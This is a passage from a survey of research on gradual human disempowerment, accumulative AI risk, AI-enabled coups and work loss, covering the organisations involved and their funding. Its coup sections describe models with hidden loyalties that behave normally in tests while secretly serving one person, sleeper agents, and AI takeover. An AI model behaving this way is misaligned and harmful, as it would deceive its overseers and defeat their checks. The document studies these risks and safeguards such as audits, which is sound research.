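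RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* focuses on groups that make decisions together. A decisive coalition is a set of members whose agreement is enough to settle the outcome. On a five-member lending committee that decides by majority, any three members form one. If AI systems replace two members, the three remaining people can still carry a vote on their own. After a third replacement, the AI systems can decide without them. Because no single replacement looks dramatic, RAND recommends that organisations track how many humans belong to such coalitions over time, set minimum numbers for areas such as government and the military, and check whether they could return decisions to people. Counting seats is much easier than measuring influence in general, but it would miss a committee of five people who all follow the same AI adviser.

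An August 2026 model deals with something close to that case. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) follows one person who repeatedly takes advice from an AI system and scores the loss as

Dis_t = V_alone − E[V_t].

V_alone is how well the person could have done with no adviser, judged by the goals they started with. V_t is the value, by those same goals, of where their behaviour is leading at time t, and E is the average over the ways the interaction might go. If the person could have reached 10 alone and can expect 7 after a year of advice, the index is 3. The index is the loss from the person's worse position plus the loss from the adviser's continuing hold over their choices, minus a credit if the adviser is benevolent. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by their own choices, whatever their goals are.

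The model excludes advice that changes what the person wants, a case left for future work. This simplifies the mathematics, but the argument about culture is mostly about such changes. The model also has only one person and one adviser, with no competing firms or governments. It makes one part of the theory precise but provides little evidence about whether the other parts are true.

### Experiments and newer groups

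An adviser or assistant can also take power from someone it isn't advising. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates an AI assistant helping one user in a simple grid world shared with a bystander. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 percent of the generated settings, depending on the assistant. The rate was highest with an assistant that guessed the user's goal, helped achieve it and could also intervene directly. It was lowest with an equally capable assistant that instead tried to widen the user's options. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

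The percentages describe a particular set of computer-generated layouts, so they don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. The more useful finding is that helping one person faithfully can reduce another person's power, even without rivalry between firms or bad intentions. This supports Douglas's complaint about readers who see only competition. Evidence from real users is also starting to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with an AI assistant, explicitly connects its findings to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues.

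*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a different cause. Policymakers tend to focus on conspicuous problems and neglect serious but dull ones. The paper argues that once AI systems allocate resources in the same way, human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, and institutions cut it. It presents this as the main mechanism of gradual disempowerment, which seems too strong. In the original argument, a government funded by AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens even if its officials pay attention to the right problems.

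New organisations are also adopting the theme. The Human Agency Project, which describes itself as an independent research institute in Ireland, dates from 2026 and studies whether people still direct their own lives as they hand more over to machines. It says it has a 42-page founding preprint, *The Quiet Extinction*, and a validated questionnaire with six dimensions. It is unclear from the institute's website how many people work there.

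Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that serves several causes, is a less clear case. In a post on its 2025 results, its chief executive, Marcus A. Davis, calls it a "meta organization" that brings about change through other organisations. Individual papers it produces on disempowerment could count as dedicated work, but the organisation as a whole wouldn't.

Individual writers have also taken up the subject, including Collins, who came to it through an introductory course on AGI strategy and wrote *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026). He had previously argued for handing more decisions to machines, because statistical predictions have beaten human judgement in some fields since the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in 1954. He still thinks society should take those gains and agrees with the reasons for each small handover, but he worries about where the handovers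 lead.

| Group | People | Place | Latest output | Known funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Research | Kulveit, Douglas, Gavenčiak and others | Prague, with posts in London and the San Francisco Bay Area | Douglas's project list (May 2025); disempowerment fellowship (October 2025) | Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others |
| University of Toronto | Duvenaud | Toronto | Post-AGI workshops (2025 and 2026) | Schwartz Reisman Institute, for the first workshop |
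| Evitable | Krueger | — | Public advocacy (2026) | — |
| RAND | — | United States | Formal model of lost human agency | — |
| The Human Agency Project | — | Ireland | *The Quiet Extinction*, a preprint | — |

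## Academics who study accumulating harms and systemic risk

Kulveit and his co-authors fear that institutions will keep running but no longer need people. Another group of academics, mostly philosophers and governance researchers, fears that institutions will break down. Kasirzadeh set out this view in a paper she posted in January 2024 and published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

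An existential risk threatens human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause such an outcome. In the decisive case, a single abrupt event causes it. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine acquires computers to plan better, and uses the better plans to acquire more. Nothing slows this cycle, and the machine eventually takes the resources people need to live.

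In the accumulative case, lesser harms build up until society succumbs to a shock it might once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

Kasirzadeh explains how small harms add up using systems analysis, which traces how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. For example, a trading program's mistake can make other firms' programs react, which moves prices further and sets off more trades. In a healthy market this soon dies down, but past some threshold the market crashes. She applies the same reasoning to the economy, politics and the military together. As AI disrupts all three, each becomes less able to correct itself, and trouble in one spreads more easily to the others.

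### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a story set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person's prejudices, and forged messages are so convincing that people can't be sure who is writing to them. Criminals hijack smart fridges and mirrors, and networks of such devices attack power grids. Citizens censor themselves because they assume they are being watched. Nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs have gone, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. These figures are part of the story, not a forecast.

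Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The earlier harms matter because they have removed things people would need in order to recover. After a blackout, for instance, officials must tell people where to find clean water, but people who have learned to distrust every official message may ignore them.

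The trigger is the weakest part of the scenario. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that is fragile enough, but blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the years of erosion. The attack also has a culprit, so it would count as misuse under the Google DeepMind definition, and the structural part is society's failure to recover.

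Kasirzadeh addresses the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as today's, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

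Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching particular sectors and sharing what they find. But she doesn't say what the critical thresholds are, and without them the monitors couldn't tell how close a society was to collapse. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) approaches the same problem by trying to measure resilience. Its method is to define the kind of shock a society should withstand, identify the capacities and resources that would help, and design ways to measure them.

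*Gradual Disempowerment* lists Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, but the two describe different causes and outcomes. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, harm from AI wears away at society until it breaks down. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI does useful work so well that organisations stop depending on people, and the economy may be booming when people lose control of it. Backup generators and more secure power grids would help in the first scenario but do little in the second, where the grid works well but mostly serves somebody or something else.

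### Where the work is done

The journal version of Kasirzadeh's paper lists her affiliation as Carnegie Mellon University. She thanks audiences at the University of Edinburgh, a University of Zurich workshop on digital democracy and a sociotechnical AI safety workshop in Rio de Janeiro for their comments. These audiences mostly study AI ethics and society, so her work developed partly outside the Oxford circle that produced much of the other early research.

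Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is an older base for this kind of work. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Tallinn on his donations. Simon Beard, a researcher at the centre, co-wrote a 2020 review of methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards, which Kasirzadeh cites when she discusses the limits of such estimates. The centre also studies threats such as pandemics and climate change, so only some of its staff could count as structural AI risk researchers.

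Other academics have used Kasirzadeh's distinction. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on it to criticise a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive advanced AI. She suspects that the model leaves out slower routes to catastrophe because many people in AI safety have a narrow idea of how AI could cause one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones.

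The term "accumulative AI risk" is also now used more loosely. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to harms that build up as people talk to chatbots every day. Under this definition, an accumulative risk need not threaten civilisation, so a search for the term will now find studies of everyday chatbot use alongside studies of collapse.

Researchers who prefer the term "systemic risk" often study how one failure spreads. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives the example of a bias in a leading language model. If employers, lenders and content moderators all rely on that model, the same bias affects who gets a job, who gets a loan and whose posts stay online. *Expert Assessment* (2025) considers food production, where a fault in AI that manages irrigation or pest control could spread quickly through a connected supply chain.

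### Two ways of mapping the risks

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic survey so far. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and at KU Leuven in Belgium. His seven co-authors include Kasirzadeh and researchers linked to Oxford, MIT, Utrecht and Otago.

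Uuk and his co-authors searched three academic databases for fixed phrases such as "systemic risk". In an initial test, 24.8 percent of the results from this method were relevant, compared with 13.4 percent when the words could appear anywhere in a record. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and kept 86. From these, the team drew up 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. The categories include the economy, democracy, the environment, concentrated power, irreversible social change, discrimination, warfare and harm to animals.

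The list shows what academics have written about, but not how likely or serious the risks are. Its categories are in alphabetical order, and Uuk and his co-authors deliberately didn't judge whether the risks were plausible. They based this first version on a quick reading of the papers and planned to code them more thoroughly later. They excluded blogs and websites, so an essay such as *The Intelligence Curse* could not have qualified. They conclude that systemic risks tend to build up instead of arriving suddenly. This fits Kasirzadeh's theory but isn't independent support for it, because she is one of his co-authors.

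Uuk and his co-authors hoped to influence European law. The EU's AI Act called for guidance for companies that make general-purpose AI, and they offered their taxonomy as groundwork. They adopted the Act's broad definition of systemic risk, which covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The code of practice that followed is narrower, and its four risks don't include economic disruption or concentrated power, which are both in the taxonomy.

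Chin, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the AI Standards Lab, studies fewer risks and tries to work out how each would happen. His six are weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He chose weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because leading AI companies already test for them.

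Chin classifies each risk by seven features, including whether anyone intends it, whether one system or several are involved, and whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback loops. He then divides the path into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a weapon, the hazard is a model that can help someone make it, the event is its release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Each step suggests a safeguard, so a company could test what its model can do, and governments could try to prevent a release.

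Writing the steps down makes it easier to see where someone could intervene, but the classification still depends on the author's judgement. Chin labels the reach of mass-casualty weapons "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on people directly involved in the activity, though most victims of a biological attack would be bystanders. The method also works best when the danger starts with one model that a company can test. In Chin's own example of a knock-on effect, mass unemployment leads to political instability, but the cause may be thousands of ordinary systems that each work as intended.

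### Would people resist?

In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a single paper criticising the work of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group. His funding came from a Czech education ministry programme rather than the usual AI safety funders.

Jedlička's central complaint is that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, which makes a change grow, as when a price fall causes panic selling. In his view, they leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. He argues that they describe societies that slide into catastrophe without much opposition.

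Jedlička gives several examples of opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other people have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train models. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost theirs.

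People might also act before the technology arrives. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of superhuman AI could similarly produce laws or unrest that stop anyone from building it. Jedlička calls such a turning point a "social singularity". He expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, so he doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

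Kasirzadeh's text contains more negative feedback than Jedlička acknowledges. Her diagram shows fragility rising in a zigzag, and she explains that the dips represent local recoveries. In a footnote, she asks how to spot when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis, and calls modelling such changes a major challenge. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond by watching them more closely, but she doesn't explore cases in which society's resistance succeeds.

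Kulveit and his co-authors give reasons why resistance might fail. They call revolution the population's last resort and warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. They also describe a form of negative feedback in which societies slowly develop cultural "antibodies" to new dangers, such as spam and online radicalisation. They worry that AI will change culture too quickly for these defences to keep up.

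Jedlička also accuses both scenarios of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He cites a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe for the definition. Kulveit's group cite the same article to argue that people can refuse a technology for a while, but economic and military competition limits how long they can hold out. In their account, rivalry between firms and states, a social cause rather than a technical one, drives the change. This is a good answer to the crude form of the charge, but it doesn't show that the rivalry must continue, because governments sometimes change the rules of competition. One of Jedlička's examples is the Gauge Act of 1846, with which the British Parliament settled a commercial fight over the width of railway tracks.

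The replies show that both scenarios allow for resistance, but they don't show that resistance would fail. Screenwriters could strike because studios needed them, whereas the Kulveit argument concerns a later stage, when employers and states need almost nobody. Even if the argument is right about that stage, people might use their bargaining power while they still have it, and neither scenario examines that possibility closely.

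Jedlička doesn't show that they would succeed, either. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that disempowerment might proceed for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His critique gives strong reason to doubt any single smooth path to disaster, but less reason to think the danger is small.

### The International AI Safety Report

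The most prominent official document to discuss these risks is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs the project, and more than 100 experts contribute. Carina Prunkl, who co-wrote the Uuk taxonomy, and Stephen Clare were lead writers. As the IISD summary notes, the report classifies labour-market disruption and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks.

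The writers also make an argument close to Kasirzadeh's, that even when technical safeguards prevent particular harms, the way AI interacts with institutions and infrastructure can create new risks. They review ways of building "societal resilience", the ability of a society to resist shocks, recover from them and adapt, and describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

Their examples are checks on orders for synthetic DNA, plans for responding to cyberattacks, media literacy programmes and rules that keep a person involved in automated decisions. Human involvement might protect some autonomy, but none of these measures would replace lost wages or restore workers' bargaining power. A government that adopted all of them would be better prepared for Kasirzadeh's blackout than for the labour-market disruption that the same experts call systemic.

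## Researchers who fear that a few people will seize or inherit control

Jedlička expects people to resist, and resistance has often worked because rulers depend on other people. Some researchers fear most that a president, a general or the head of an AI company could replace those people with AI and then take power without anyone else's agreement.

### Why refusal matters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, that a few people could use AI to seize power. Taking over a country today requires many helpers, any of whom can refuse. Army units have to move, or at least stay in their barracks, and afterwards civil servants have to keep collecting taxes and paying salaries. If AI could do these jobs, and its developers had trained it to obey one person, a handful of people might manage without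 the other helpers.

One could object that small groups have seized power without AI. 80,000 Hours, whose guide to extreme power concentration Hadshar wrote, gives several cases. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains such coups as coordination games, which plotters win if they can stop other forces from acting together against them.

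This explanation probably helps Davidson and his co-authors more than it hurts them. If numbers decided coups, ten soldiers could never have won. Established democracies almost never have coups, likely in part because officers expect their colleagues to refuse. An obedient machine army would make that expectation irrelevant. In a LessWrong post mapping the subject, a member of the research group EuroSafeAI similarly argues that democracies protect themselves with legitimacy, professional norms and many separate people who can block a decision, all of which depend on a plotter needing people.

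In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that countries would no longer need an empowered population to compete, a point close to one made by Kulveit's group. He added that democracy has been the exception for most of history.

Hadshar expects an AI-backed regime to last longer than earlier ones. In an interview recorded in December 2025, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that Nazi Germany fell to rival powers and that the Soviet Union lost out to competitors that ran things differently. A single world power would have no such rivals. AI officials could also keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death. This argument is more speculative than the one about soldiers, because nobody knows whether AI systems could keep the same goals for generations.

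### How a takeover might happen

*The coup that arrived early*, a critical essay on LessWrong, condenses the paper to three dangers: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the best AI.

A head of state might openly order military AI built to obey him personally, whereas human officers would owe their loyalty to the constitution. In a crisis, he could defend this as a faster chain of command. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. One such weapon would not give a leader an army, but rules about whom these weapons obey would be easier to write before there are thousands of them.

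A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against. Someone inside an AI company, or a foreign spy, could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves one person. An army, a ministry and a bank may all run copies of the same model, so one act of tampering could affect them all. AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors, and a model with a hidden loyalty might pass it on to them. If the person it serves holds no public office, the usual checks on officials would not apply.

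How much to worry depends on how well auditors can find such loyalties. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as basic and easy to detect. Auditors could test a suspect model in a huge range of situations, study its internal workings or search its training data. They might still fail if the company refused them access or had much better AI than theirs. Hadshar's guide leaves open how well auditors would do, which seems right.

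Exclusive access to AI models would matter even if every model were honest. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If one company automated its AI research and pulled far ahead, its leaders might use their private models to plan better than everyone else, hack other countries' weapons or secretly build a military force. 80,000 Hours admits that some of this sounds like science fiction, and the scenario depends on one company having a very large lead.

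A few people might also inherit control without a coup. In Hadshar's example, the United States still holds elections, but parties use AI systems built by large technology companies to help choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best handouts. Voters grow richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. This scenario overlaps with gradual disempowerment, except that a few identifiable people end up in charge.

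In a more detailed version, one country or company would "outgrow the world". If it began with half of world output and grew 30 percent a year while everyone else grew 3 percent, it would have 99 percent after about twenty years. It would have to give up some trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept that a faction inside it might later do the same. 80,000 Hours lists these conditions itself, and together they make the scenario look unlikely without a deliberate and well-organised effort.

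Power might also stay spread out. AI research may not speed up enough for anyone to gain a lasting lead, and competition could keep strong models cheap and widely available. Fear of misaligned AI could deter plotters, since an AI able to seize a country for them might keep control of it. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving today, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration, only about the moderate kind that already exists. Her argument therefore depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

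### Forethought

Forethought is the main organization doing this research. Its leaders include Davidson, Max Dalton and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement. On its *Donate* page, Forethought names as models the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and a former research team at Open Philanthropy. All three are now closed. Forethought published more than twenty papers in its first year and launched its podcast, *ForeCast*, in February 2025.

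Forethought has offices in Oxford and Berkeley. During a hiring round in late 2025, it had six researchers, and some staff worried publicly that they thought too much alike. According to its *Careers* page as of August 2026, one staff member works on putting research into practice. This is probably Stefan Torges, the head of strategic initiatives, who focuses on coups. He works on policy proposals and on technical methods for finding hidden loyalties, and he wants AI companies' security teams to guard against tampering as well as theft.

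Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives an unusually detailed budget. The baseline for 2026 was $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time equivalents, and a larger version was $5.1 million for 16.02. Both come to a little under $320,000 per full-time equivalent, including programme costs and overheads as well as pay. Forethought had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on the baseline budget. It asked for $2.4 million to extend that budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to fund the larger one until then.

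Forethought wrote in its appeal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, that it had already raised $5.2 million in the previous twelve months. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, and Longview Philanthropy had both endorsed it to other donors. But Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, did not think Forethought fit its preferences, so Coefficient Giving could recommend the group without funding it.

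Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who distributes grants through Manifund, gave money to Forethought. He wrote that he had not engaged much with its work and was relying on the judgment of people he respects. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, commented that the work had been among the biggest influences on his research. Perez's comment is better evidence that the work is useful, because he was describing its effect on what he did.

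Forethought doesn't appear to have announced whether it raised the $3.9 million. It probably raised at least part of it, since it was still hiring in August 2026, only four months before its baseline funding was due to run out. It was still publishing in November.

Its plans for 2026 included more research on how coups might happen and more work with AI companies on safeguards. It meant to pass its work on military command structures to organisations better placed to do it. It also planned to study the character of AI models, deals with AI systems that might otherwise turn on people, and the governance of outer space.

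Forethought's published work was broader still. Between April and early October 2026, Forethought and MacAskill posted twenty pieces on the Effective Altruism Forum, none with "coup" in the title. Six belonged to *Better Futures*, a series MacAskill was already discussing in August 2025. It argues for aiming at a very good future as well as survival. The others covered rules for AI behaviour, how middle-sized countries could avoid falling behind, and whether companies will put data centres in space.

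Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter carried two new items in November. In one, James Tillman explains why some AI models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever did in training. In the other, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. The launch discussion is about concentrated power. Tillman's essay is relevant because a company that can buy better results with more computing would gain more from being rich. Even so, perhaps three to five of Forethought's thirteen or so staff do dedicated work on power concentration, a guess based on their published roles.

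Forethought cites 80,000 Hours' high ranking of power concentration as evidence of its own influence. Hadshar wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to the subject and MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so the ranking is better evidence that the two organisations agree than that Forethought persuaded outsiders.

Serhat, a critic on Manifund, questioned the evidence behind the research. In Forethought's model of runaway software progress, progress accelerates only if the improvement researchers get from additional effort is above a certain threshold. Estimates for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, and the threshold falls within that range. Serhat also asked what evidence shows how likely the various coups are, and how anyone could test whether the safeguards work. These are fair questions, and most safeguards would be hard to test in a real experiment. Audits for hidden loyalties are an exception, because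 one team can plant a loyalty in a test model and another can try to find it.

### The smaller groups

The size of the other groups is harder to estimate, partly because most of them also work on other subjects. 80,000 Hours says "a few dozen people" work on the problem, and the EuroSafeAI member thinks perhaps a dozen do so full-time. 80,000 Hours' list of interested organisations also includes Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which mostly do technical safety work, and the Future of Life Institute, which ran a $4 million grant programme on the subject.

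The Institute for Law & AI is a legal research organisation that grew out of the Legal Priorities Project. Its researcher Cullen O'Keefe is the lead author of *Law-Following AI*, which 80,000 Hours calls the main paper on its topic. *Law-Following AI* proposes designing AI agents that refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should. This would preserve some of the protection that people now provide by refusing such orders. It works less well against a ruler who can rewrite the law or declare an emergency, and a model with a hidden loyalty might obey the law only until breaking it would serve that loyalty. Davidson discussed the downsides of law-abiding AI on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

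The Institute for Progress is a Washington think tank that mainly studies science and innovation policy, so only a small part of its staff and budget could count as dedicated to this problem. It contributed a brief on preventing AI sleeper agents, which are models that someone has tampered with but that behave normally until a particular moment. Officials who fear foreign sabotage have reason to adopt such protections even if they have never heard of AI-enabled coups. Tighter security concentrates power somewhat by making it harder for capabilities to spread, but 80,000 Hours expects the benefit to outweigh this because the same security makes it harder for insiders to corrupt a model.

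The AI Futures Project is Daniel Kokotajlo's group. He used to work at OpenAI and is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about very fast AI progress. In one of its two endings, people bring AI under control and a small committee then directs the most powerful systems. Kokotajlo has since promoted a set of proposals called Plan A, which 80,000 Hours lists among possible remedies for power concentration. He also publicly supports Forethought and says he would probably want to work there if he didn't have his present job.

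Formation Research studies lock-in, a state in which an arrangement, such as one group's rule, becomes so stable that later generations can't change it. It has published a survey of power concentration. Finnveden had worked on lock-in with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman before the coups paper. Lock-in concerns how long a regime lasts, so it covers both good and bad rulers, and even a benevolent ruler could make a mistake permanent.

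EuroSafeAI's map is for technical people who want to help. It uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political, and suggests that military and political dangers get the least attention. One idea is to require several people to authorise any major action by an AI system. Another is to build AI systems with different allegiances that check each other, as James Madison hoped rival politicians would.

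### Whom to fear

Hadshar lists several disagreements among people who worry about power concentration. Some mainly fear a company head, who controls the models and can tamper with them, while others mainly fear a head of state, who already has an army and the legal authority to command it. The remedies can conflict, since government inspection of AI companies would make a company coup harder but could also give officials the access they need to stage their own.

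Audits for hidden loyalties raise a version of the same problem. Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company might build in a hidden loyalty so that it could switch its models off if a government turned them against the public. An audit would find that loyalty too. Secret loyalties would still be hard to defend on this basis, since outsiders couldn't tell which companies meant well.

The camp also disagrees about whether people will seize power deliberately or gain it through economic forces. Hadshar finds the distinction confusing, because strong economic pressure can act much like an opponent. If she had to choose, she would worry more about people who seek power deliberately, since powerful people already act strategically. She thinks both dangers get worse if people can't tell what is happening, for instance because biased AI advisers might mislead journalists, judges and voters. She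 found surprisingly little research on how this would work. She wants more transparency about who uses which AI capabilities and with how much computing power, which would help against either danger.

Researchers disagree about how many people count as "a few". Some worry about one person or a small circle, and others about thousands of people whom nobody can hold to account. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs try to settle what extreme power concentration covers, and they treat the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how the risk could arise. *The coup that arrived early* argues that events have already overtaken parts of Davidson and his co-authors' framing, and that the institutions meant to prevent such risks may be reproducing them.

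Some people see a human takeover as a separate problem from an AI takeover, and others see them as two forms of the same problem. Davidson compares them step by step. In both cases, people build superhuman AI that then seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup attempt could lead to an AI takeover, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with power and would have few people left to keep it in check.

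One argument for concentrating power is that a single AI developer would have no rivals, and so less reason to cut corners on safety, and a single world power would have nobody to fight. 80,000 Hours answers that the struggle to become the single winner could make everyone more reckless, and that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers. Its point about the struggle is persuasive, but 80,000 Hours says less about whether those agreements are likely.

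### Whether publicity makes it worse

People who study power grabs worry that their work might encourage them. Publishing how a small group could take over a country may give someone the idea. Talk of coups could also start a scramble in which leaders try to seize power because they think their rivals will. And anyone who expects to gain from AI could start opposing safeguards that they would otherwise have ignored.

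Hadshar's guide advises people without good judgement on such matters, or without colleagues who have it, to work on something else. It recommends milder words, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". It also favours work that a would-be dictator can't easily use, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed descriptions of how a takeover would work.

By these standards, *AI-enabled coups* was a risky paper, because it has a provocative title and describes how takeovers might happen. Its best defence is probably that the general idea isn't much of a secret, since any ruler can see the appeal of soldiers who never refuse, while someone had to work out the safeguards. That defence is weaker for detailed methods of corrupting a model, which could help an attacker as much as an auditor. Asking for private feedback before publishing such details would take little effort.

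| Group | Main concern | People | Size or budget | Work on this subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Coups and rapid AI progress | Davidson, Hadshar, MacAskill, Dalton, Torges | $4.1 million for 12.93 FTE (2026 baseline) | *AI-enabled coups* |
| Institute for Law & AI | AI that refuses illegal orders | O'Keefe | — | *Law-Following AI* |
| Institute for Progress | Tampered models | — | — | Brief on sleeper agents |
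| AI Futures Project | Very fast AI progress | Kokotajlo | — | *AI 2027*, Plan A |
| Formation Research | Lock-in | — | — | Survey of power concentration |
| EuroSafeAI | Technical safeguards | — | — | Map of the problem |

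## Economists and groups preparing for a society with less human work

Hadshar's example of oligarchs governing a country without jobs assumes the loss of work. Some economists and small organisations study how likely that loss is, what it would do to wages, and how people without wages could get a secure income.

### The intelligence curse and Workshop Labs

In April 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published a series of essays on the intelligence curse. They use a comparison with oil states to explain why governments might stop investing in people. They also describe how firms would come to need fewer people, a process they call "pyramid replacement". A large firm usually has many junior employees, fewer managers and a handful of executives. AI takes over the juniors' drafting and research first, so the firm hires fewer graduates. As the systems improve, the firm needs fewer managers, and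 eventually fewer executives. The early stage is easy to miss because the firm can hire less without laying anyone off.

Drago and Laine want to protect society against AI catastrophes, put AI in the hands of ordinary people and bring institutions closer to them. Protection supports the other two aims because fear of engineered diseases and cyberattacks is the best argument for letting only a few trusted bodies control powerful AI.

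In an interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast in *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago recommends investing in open-source AI so that the owners of a few leading models can't charge whatever they like. This would probably hold prices down, but it wouldn't do much for wages, because a translator is no better off competing with a free model than with an expensive one. The proposal also conflicts with advice from people who study coups, who want companies to guard their models closely. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't take the copies back.

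Drago is also a co-founder of Workshop Labs, a company that aims to keep people economically useful. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) describes the company's approach as privacy-preserving and discusses tacit knowledge, the know-how people seldom write down, as a barrier to automation. For example, a repair technician may be able to tell from the sound of a pump which part is failing. If her employer records how she does this and trains a model on the recordings, it may no longer need her, whereas she might take on more customers if she trains a private model that only she controls. Workshop Labs was still preparing its public launch at the time of the rebroadcast, so it had no results to judge.

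If enough other technicians sell their know-how, a general model will learn to diagnose pumps without her, and her private model will lose its value. Each technician therefore has a reason to sell before the others do. Drago advises people to guard their know-how, but that protects them for long only if their competitors guard theirs too.

Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is making a similar bet on a larger scale. In March 2026 it signalled that it wanted to build tools that work with people instead of fully automating their work, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). In July it released its first model, Inkling, which Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) presents as a bet that businesses want AI they can customise. Thinking Machines concedes that Inkling isn't the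 strongest model available. Giving customers control of a model protects workers only when the workers are the customers, and Thinking Machines is targeting businesses. An employer could adapt the model to a department's know-how and then cut the department.

### Will wages collapse?

Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* describes two views of how AI will affect jobs. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, expect AI to disrupt many jobs but create more than it destroys, as earlier technologies did. Many other academics and technologists think that this time machines could push people to the margins of the workforce.

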